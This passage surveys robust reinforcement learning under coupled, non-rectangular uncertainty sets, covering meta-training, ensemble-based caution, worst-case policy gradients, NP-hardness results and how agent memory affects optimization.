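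In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested a theoretical prediction that meta-training produces Bayes-optimal behaviour, which has the best possible average performance over the training distribution. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits whose optimal solutions they could compute, each lasting 20 steps. For each task, they trained ten networks with LSTM memory, a standard recurrent design.

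The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents. To compare their internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues trained one network to translate the optimal agent's memory states into the recurrent network's, and another to do the reverse. The translated states produced outputs that closely matched the originals, which suggests that the recurrent network stored much the same information as the optimal agent, such as how often each arm had produced a reward. The similarity of the memory states themselves is weaker evidence, because untrained networks often did about as well on that measure.

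This is good evidence that gradient descent can find policies that learn within an episode, but it is less informative about coupled dynamics. The optimal solutions for the bandits assume that the arms' rewards are independent, so pulling one arm reveals nothing about the other, and only successive pulls of the same arm are linked. Peng and colleagues' robot arm, which also did better with memory, is a more realistic case, but that result does not show what information the policy stored.

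Bayes-optimal behaviour also need not be robust, even under the least favourable training distribution, as the two-button example showed. In Grand-Clément's example, with left and right equally likely to be good, meta-training doesn't favour choosing the first move by coin flip over going left first, although the coin flip guarantees more. But most of the gain comes from memory, which meta-training does reward. Without memory, training on the same average could produce a policy that always goes left and guarantees nothing.

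### Caution learned from disagreement

Meta-training can also produce ambiguity-averse agents, which avoid options whose odds or payoffs they can't assess. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) did this by changing the agent's training experience while keeping average return as the objective.

In the main experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues, the agent chooses between two urns of ten coloured marbles and draws one marble. The reward is 1 for green, −1 for red and 0 for white. They first train an ensemble of networks on these three colours, each separately and from different initial weights. The networks' value estimates agree for urns with familiar colours but diverge when an urn contains an unfamiliar colour, and the spread grows with the number of unfamiliar marbles.

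Another network, the meta-policy, then learns to use the ensemble's estimates to choose actions. In the urn experiments, it receives the mean and spread of the estimates for each action but not the contents of the urns. It trains on urns that also include blue marbles, which the ensemble has never seen. The meta-policy learns to treat disagreement within the ensemble as a reason to avoid an action if blue marbles reduce the agent's reward, and as a reason to choose it if they give a high reward.

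In the test, one urn contained only white marbles, and the other could contain yellow ones, which were not in the training data for the ensemble or the meta-policy. As the number of yellow marbles rose, agents with bad experience of blue marbles chose the white urn more often, and those with good experience chose it less often. The pattern was similar in a grid world where agents could collect marbles of a new colour. The cautious agents collected fewer of the new marbles, but also slightly fewer of the rewarding green ones, because they had more marbles to steer around.

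Grau-Moya and colleagues define ambiguity aversion with a worst-case formula, but their training never takes a minimum over models, so the method does not compute a worst case over a coupled set. The ensemble members differ in their initial weights and do not represent different possible environments. The agent's caution depends on whether unfamiliar things happened to turn out badly during training.

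Training each ensemble member on a different model would not solve the problem. In the two-model example, the members would disagree at L about the bet but agree about playing safe. A meta-policy that avoids disagreement would therefore play safe, as the worst-case Bellman backup does.

### Narrowing the set before taking the worst case

Xie and colleagues' agent, SIRSA (System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation), combines learning and caution more directly. It begins each episode with a range for every unknown parameter. An ensemble of networks predicts the parameters from the agent's recent history, and the mean and spread of these predictions define a new, usually smaller, range at each step. The policy network takes the state and this range as inputs and is trained to do well in the worst part of the range.

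One of their tasks shows why an agent might need both abilities. A robot arm must insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box fits only small pegs, while the farther one fits all sizes. The arm can find out how strongly its motors respond after a few movements, but it can't measure the peg without trying to insert it. It should therefore adapt to the motors and be cautious about the peg.

Xie and colleagues tested each policy on 20 new parameter ranges, sampling 50 environments from each and recording the lowest return. The table compares SIRSA with two alternatives. One adapts but maximizes its average return, and the other is a cautious policy that receives the initial range but does not update it. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

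| Task | Adapts only | Cautious only | SIRSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass steering around an obstacle | 37.6 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| Four-legged Minitaur robot | 174.0 | 183.1 | 187.8 |
| Half-cheetah (simulated runner) | 3,774 | 3,806 | 4,146 |
| Peg insertion | 73.7 | 70.6 | 83.4 |

SIRSA scores highest in every row, but its lead clearly exceeds the error bars of both alternatives only on peg insertion. On the half-cheetah, a simpler method that averages the actions of several policies reached 3,988, close to SIRSA's score. When the initial range covered every half-cheetah parameter setting in the study, SIRSA's return was 4,281, against 3,360 for the cautious policy and 1,516 for ordinary EPOpt.

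SIRSA's procedure is close to model-by-model updating, so the agent can reverse its plans as described earlier. How much this matters depends on how quickly the range shrinks. Once the agent has identified the kernel, there is no coupling left to lose, and planning the rest of the episode is an ordinary decision problem. The danger of reversal is greatest for parameters like peg size, which stay uncertain until the agent has committed itself.

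### Gradient ascent on the worst hidden model

None of these training methods directly maximizes the lowest full-episode return of a policy with memory. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, maximize that return for finite sets of models. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only limited information about the current state. A hidden-model POMDP is the partially observable counterpart of a multi-environment MDP, with a known list of POMDPs from which nature picks one for the whole episode.

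The policy is a finite-state controller. It has a small number of memory nodes, and trainable probabilities determine which action it takes and which node it moves to after each observation. It is not a neural network, but gradient ascent trains it in much the same way. The algorithm, RFPG, alternates between using a verification tool to find the model in which the current controller has the lowest expected return and taking ten gradient steps to improve the controller on that model. Improving the return in one model can lower it in another, so RFPG keeps the best controller it has found so far.

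Galesloot and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has an obstacle in one of three places. The agent can't see its own position, only whether an obstacle is in its current row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A controller optimized for one location averages at least one collision in at least one of the other two cases. RFPG found a controller with just two memory nodes. In all three cases, its expected penalty corresponds to at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting the obstacle once.

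In their main experiments, Galesloot and colleagues used six benchmarks, each with between 81 and about 131,000 models. The four baselines could not handle the full sets, so they ran on random subsets of ten models. Two baselines optimize a controller for each model separately and keep the most robust one. The other two maximize the average return over the ten models, which amounts to domain randomization with memory. In each pair, one baseline uses gradient ascent and the other uses SAYNT, an existing POMDP solver. Every method had a one-hour time limit.

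The table shows worst-case performance averaged over ten subsets, where higher is better. In the two middle columns, a score of 1 matches RFPG trained on the same ten models. In the last two columns, a score of 1 matches RFPG trained on the full set.

| Benchmark | Models in full set | Gradient ascent on the average, tested on the ten | Best baseline, tested on the ten | Best baseline, tested on the full set | RFPG trained on ten, tested on the full set |
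|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles(10,2) | 81 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles(8,5) | about 12,000 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The comparison with gradient ascent on the average is the most useful, because both methods train the same kind of controller on the same ten models. Training on the worst model did better on all six benchmarks, by at most 5 per cent on the three smaller ones and by 15 to 39 per cent on the others. Both methods respect the coupling and have memory, so the gain comes from training for the worst case instead of the average.

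On the full sets, RFPG had the advantage of training on every model, but the best baseline still beat it on Network and Avoid. Galesloot and colleagues also tried a version of RFPG that improves the controller on a randomly chosen model instead of the worst one. This version was competitive on Network. On DPM it did much worse, and its performance fluctuated widely during training, because random draws from so many models seldom include the difficult ones.

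These results show that gradient ascent can improve the worst-case return over a coupled set when the policy has memory. However, RFPG relies on exact descriptions of all the models, both to find the worst one and to compute its gradients, whereas a deep learning agent usually must estimate returns from sampled episodes. RFPG also does not always find the best controller. On Avoid, controllers trained on only ten models scored 23 per cent better in the worst case over all 1,600 models than controllers trained on the full set.

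## Whether gradient methods find the coupled optimum

Galesloot and colleagues' gradient ascent preserved the coupling but did not find the best controller on one benchmark. A gradient method on a coupled set has to find the worst model for the current policy and keep improving the policy as the worst model changes. It can fail at either task even without assuming rectangularity.

### The gradient of a worst-case return

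Let J(π) be the worst-case return of π, the minimum of R(π, P) over the kernels P in 𝒫. Suppose a single kernel P* is the worst for the current policy. A small change in the policy then changes J at the same rate as it changes the return under P*. The gradient of J is therefore the ordinary policy gradient with P* held fixed, a result known as Danskin's theorem. For a policy stored as a table of action probabilities, it is

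∂J / ∂π(s, a) = d*(s) × Q*(s, a)

Here d*(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in s and then following π, both under P*. For a neural network, the chain rule turns these numbers into gradients for the weights.

This derivation doesn't need rectangularity. In the two-model example, let q be the probability of betting at L. Then

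J(q) = min(0.37 − 0.27q, 0.03 + 0.07q)

where the first term is the return under A and the second is the return under B. B is the worst model for every q below 1, so the slope is 0.07, and gradient ascent raises q until the agent always bets, which is the coupled optimum. Unlike the worst-case Bellman backup, the gradient takes all its values from one model.

At q = 1 the two models tie, and the slope is 0.07 under B but −0.27 under A. If an algorithm follows A's slope there, q decreases for one step, after which B is the worst model again and q rises. With a step size of η, q never falls more than 0.27η below 1.

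A learner that estimates the two returns from sampled episodes will sometimes mistake A for the worst model. Each mistake lowers q by 0.27η and each correct choice raises it by 0.07η, so q stops rising on average once 7 in 34 choices are mistakes. It stops near 0.9 with 100 episodes per model and near 0.99 with 10,000. The loss is small, since betting with probability 0.9 still guarantees a return of 0.093.

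### Finding the worst model

With two models, the algorithm can find the worst case by comparing their returns. For general convex uncertainty sets, finding the worst case is NP-hard, and there is a short proof by reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

Take a directed graph with n nodes and treat each node as a state with one action. Let 𝒫 contain every kernel that moves only along the graph's edges and in which the probabilities of entering each node, summed over all the nodes it can be entered from, add up to 1. This set is convex, and the condition on entering probabilities couples the states. The process starts at node 1 and earns a reward of 1 on every visit to it, so the adversary wants these visits to be rare. If τ is the random number of steps between visits, the return is

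1 / (1 − E[γ^τ])

Because of the condition on entering probabilities, the process spends equal time, in the long run, at each node it keeps visiting. The average of τ is therefore at most n. Since γ^τ is a convex function of τ, its average is at least γⁿ, and it equals γⁿ only if every round trip takes exactly n steps, which requires the process to follow a Hamiltonian cycle. The worst-case return is thus 1/(1 − γⁿ) if the graph has such a cycle, and higher otherwise. With three nodes and γ = 0.9, a full cycle gives a return of 3.69, while a loop between two nodes gives 5.26. Finding the worst-case return is therefore at least as hard as detecting a Hamiltonian cycle, which is NP-hard.

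*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) gives two ways to search for the worst model. The first takes gradient steps on the adversary's parameters and adds random noise so that the search can leave poor local solutions. It gets arbitrarily close to the worst case, but the paper's bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The second is a Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the adversary's problem. It needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach tolerance ε, but leaves an error that depends on how much more damage the adversary could do, in the linear approximation, if it could choose from the set's s-rectangular extension. The method is therefore most reliable on sets that are already nearly rectangular.

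Both methods assume a convex set of parameters and a kernel that depends linearly on them. A pendulum's motion doesn't depend linearly on its mass and length, so the guarantees don't carry over directly to most physics simulators.

Simulators with only a few uncertain parameters have an advantage, however. With two parameters and 50 values of each, the designer can test a policy on all 2,500 combinations, running whole episodes with each one, which preserves the coupling. If returns change smoothly with the parameters, a fine enough grid comes close to the true worst case. With ten parameters, the same grid has about 10¹⁷ points. A search such as IWOCS's can replace the grid, but it may miss the worst model if the return has several local minima. The lowest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too low, so it's worth testing the selected model again on fresh episodes.

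Some larger coupled sets have enough structure that the hardness proofs don't apply to them. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study balls of the form ‖P − P̂‖ₚ ≤ β, where P̂ is a nominal kernel and the norm covers the whole transition table. The adversary has one budget for all states, so a large change at one state leaves less for the others. The older NP-hardness proof encodes an integer program in a set with many linear constraints, and Kumar and colleagues point out that a ball has only one constraint of this kind.

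Kumar and colleagues treat the ball as a union of (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among the state-action pairs. For any given division, the worst kernel shifts probability in the same direction at every pair, by an amount proportional to that pair's share. They can therefore search over the division and the direction instead of the whole transition table. The radius must be small enough that no probability becomes negative. This result is about evaluating a policy. For improving policies, they cite a global convergence guarantee that has since turned out to be wrong.

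A designer can also give up some accuracy to make the problem tractable. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) replaces a coupled parameter set with one of several rectangular sets that contain it, and compares the computation needed to build each set and solve the resulting problem. This replacement brings back the conservatism of a rectangular extension.

### A trap with two kernels

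Gradient steps can stop at a bad policy even if the worst model is known exactly. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example that has only three states, two actions and two kernels. The example uses costs instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better.

Two of the states are ordinary, and the third is a toll state with a cost of 1 per visit. One ordinary state is exposed and the other is sheltered, and switching kernels swaps these roles. The first action always leads from an ordinary state to the exposed state at no cost. The second action keeps the agent in place if it is in the sheltered state, and sends it through the toll state to the sheltered state if it is in the exposed state. The agent starts in each ordinary state with probability 0.45 and in the toll state with probability 0.1. The discount factor γ is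 0.9.

An agent that always takes the first action pays only if it starts in the toll state, so its cost is 0.1. An agent that always takes the second action also pays one step later if it starts in the exposed state, so its cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505. A policy between the two is worse than either, because the agent keeps leaving the shelter and paying to get back:

| Probability of the first action in both ordinary states | Worst-case cost |
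|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

Suppose the agent always takes the second action and then raises the probability of the first action by a small amount x in one ordinary state. If that state is exposed, the cost falls by about 0.04x, since the agent incurs it slightly later. If the state is sheltered, the cost rises by about 7.3x. Changing both states at once doesn't help, because one of them is sheltered under every kernel. Kitamura and colleagues prove that subgradient descent (gradient descent that can also handle ties between models) stays close to this policy if it starts there and takes small enough steps.

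Whether a gradient method finds the good policy depends on where it starts. Small steps from equal probabilities for both actions lead to the good policy, but only narrowly, because the cost peaks when the probability of the first action is about 0.47, just below the starting value of 0.5.

The worst-case Bellman backup selects the optimal policy in this problem, because no kernel in the rectangular extension can send an agent from an ordinary state to the toll state if the agent always takes the first action. In the two-model example, the backup fails and the gradient succeeds. A designer could therefore start from the backup's policy, follow the coupled gradient, and keep the best policy found. This finds the optimum in both examples. In general, the resulting policy can't have a lower worst-case return than the backup's policy, but it may still not be optimal.

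### What went wrong in the earlier proofs

Several papers had claimed that gradient methods reach the best memoryless policy on any closed uncertainty set if they can find the worst model. The claim relied on subgradient dominance, the property that a policy's worst-case return falls short of the best achievable one by at most a constant times the slope at that policy. If this property holds, the slope can be zero only at an optimum.

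An ordinary decision process with one kernel has this property if episodes can start in every state. The difficulty arises when two models are equally bad, because the slopes under them can point in opposite directions and average to zero. Kitamura and colleagues show that a proof in an earlier paper by Kitamura and others is faulty because it does not account for this possibility. They also refute a 2023 convergence proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik, which contains a different mistake.

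Li and colleagues combined their search for the worst model with policy gradient steps and claimed a near-optimal policy after on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates. Kitamura and colleagues list this claim among the beliefs that their results overturn. Li and colleagues' proof does make the same mistake about ties, so the claim lacks a valid proof for convex coupled sets, but the two-kernel example doesn't refute it for those sets. If the uncertainty set also contains all mixtures of the two kernels, the worst one for an agent that always takes the second action is the even mixture, with a cost of about 3.17. Under that mixture the first action is better in both ordinary states, so descent leaves the trap.

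No efficient algorithm can solve the problem for all finite sets of models unless P = NP. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding even a near-optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, although evaluating a given policy on a finite list of models is easy. They encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and at least one must hold.

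The construction has one kernel per clause. The agent arrives at a state that identifies the clause, picks one of its three variables, and declares that variable true or false. If the declaration doesn't satisfy the clause, the agent incurs a cost at every step from then on. A memoryless agent must treat a variable the same way whichever clause led to it, so its declarations amount to one assignment for all the clauses. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the best worst-case cost is 0. Otherwise it is at least 0.5γ³/(1 − γ), or about 3.6 for γ = 0.9, so any sufficiently good policy would reveal whether such an assignment exists.

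### Conditions that remove the trap

Kitamura and colleagues also give two conditions, either of which restores subgradient dominance if episodes can start in every state:

- Every policy has only one worst transition kernel.
- Every policy has a robust action-value function, meaning that one of its worst models assigns every state and action at least as high a cost as the other worst models do.

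A robust action-value function prevents the conflict in the trap, because any action that improves the policy according to this function improves it under all the tied models. Such a function exists for (s,a)-rectangular and r-rectangular sets. Whether one exists for s-rectangular sets is still an open question, although dynamic programming solves those problems efficiently.

Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the two-model example, A and B tie when the agent always bets and give the bet different values, yet gradient ascent reaches the optimum. The resulting bound on training time is very loose. It grows with (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9, so it is of little use for predicting training time in practice.

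Penalizing the adversary for moving away from a nominal kernel can guarantee a unique worst kernel on a convex coupled set. Kitamura and colleagues show that a sufficiently large penalty on the squared distance does this without rectangularity. But the penalty changes the objective. A larger penalty keeps the adversary closer to the nominal kernel, so the agent gets less protection against distant models in the set.

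The condition of a single worst kernel also holds when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, study a coupled ball of reward functions, in which the adversary has one budget α for the whole reward table. The worst-case return is then

return under the nominal rewards − α‖d‖_q

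where d lists the expected discounted visits to each state-action pair and the norm ‖·‖_q depends on the shape of the ball. The adversary lowers the reward most where the agent goes most often, so spreading visits out reduces the damage. With γ = 0.9 there are 10 discounted visits to distribute. For a Euclidean ball, the penalty is 10α if they all go to one pair and about 7.1α if they are split equally between two.

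With known transitions, this problem is easy because the possible visit counts form a convex set and the return is linear in them. The worst-case return is then a minimum of linear functions, which is concave, so every local maximum is a global one. Gadot and colleagues prove that policy gradient gets within ε of the optimum in on the order of 1/ε steps when the uncertain rewards lie in an Lp ball with p strictly between 1 and infinity. In simulations with a car on a hill and a four-legged robot, their method did better than ordinary training and domain randomization when the rewards differed greatly from those in training.

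The argument fails when the transitions are uncertain, because the same policy then produces different visit counts under each kernel. Kitamura and colleagues prove that near-optimal policies are also NP-hard to find when the costs are coupled, even if the transitions are (s,a)-rectangular. A designer who wants several safety cost limits to all hold under the worst kernel faces this kind of problem.

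Other recent work extends worst-case gradients beyond tabular problems. Wang and Si describe a method by Satheesh and colleagues that handles general policy parametrizations and coupled sets, and converts average-reward problems into discounted ones with an entropy bonus. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) derive gradients for systems described by differential equations. The adversary's gradient for a parameter such as mass sums that parameter's effects along the whole trajectory, so it accounts for the coupling. But their convergence proof assumes smooth dynamics and limited changes in the kernel between the adversary's updates, and they acknowledge that the proof may also need rectangularity or a correction for coupled sets.

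### What memory changes

The trap and the 3-SAT result concern memoryless policies stored as tables. Replacing the table with a larger network doesn't remove the trap, because small changes in the network's weights produce small changes in its policy. If no nearby policy is better, no nearby setting of the weights is better either.

Memory matters more, because an agent that remembers which clause it saw can declare whatever satisfies that clause, so its cost is 0 on every 3-SAT instance. This proof of hardness therefore doesn't apply to agents with memory, though memory doesn't make coupled problems easy in general.

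In the two-kernel example, an agent with memory can flip a coin at the start to choose one of the two actions, then take that action throughout. Its expected cost is the average of 0.1 and 0.505, about 0.30, under both kernels. A memoryless agent that flips a coin at every step has a cost of 1.94. Shifting the odds of the initial coin flip toward the good policy steadily lowers the cost.

The same idea works for any problem with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. For every history h that ends with the agent about to act, and every action a, define the weight

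x(h, a) = the product of the policy's probabilities for all the actions in h and for a

The probability of a complete course of events is its weight x multiplied by the transition probabilities along the way, so for a fixed kernel the expected return is linear in the weights. The only constraints on the weights are that they are nonnegative and that the weights of the actions after each history add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. These constraints are linear, so the valid weights form a convex set. The worst-case return is a minimum of linear functions, which makes it concave whatever the shape of the uncertainty set. Every local maximum is therefore global, and gradient ascent on the weights with suitable step sizes converges to the best worst-case return.

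This fails for a memoryless policy because the agent can visit a state more than once. The same action probability then appears several times in the product, and the return is no longer linear in it. The two-model example avoids this because the agent makes only one decision, so q is already such a weight.

However, this requires one weight for each complete sequence. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 40¹⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁶. Concavity also doesn't make the worst model easier to find. The Hamiltonian-cycle proof shows that the problem is NP-hard even when the agent has no decisions to make.

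The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks either. A network, even one with memory, outputs a probability for the next action, and the weight of a sequence is a product of many of these outputs. The worst-case return is concave in the sequence weights but usually not in the network's parameters.

In the two-kernel example, suppose an agent with full memory takes the second action after every history. Moving a little weight to the sequence in which it takes the first action at every step would lower its cost immediately. But if it only raises the probability of the first action at the start, it sometimes leaves the shelter, takes the second action at the next step and pays the toll. To benefit, it must also change what it does after taking the first action. Those situations never arise under its current policy, so the gradient for its choices there is zero. Random exploration would make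 them arise occasionally and produce a small gradient. That may let the agent escape its current policy, but the concavity argument doesn't guarantee it.
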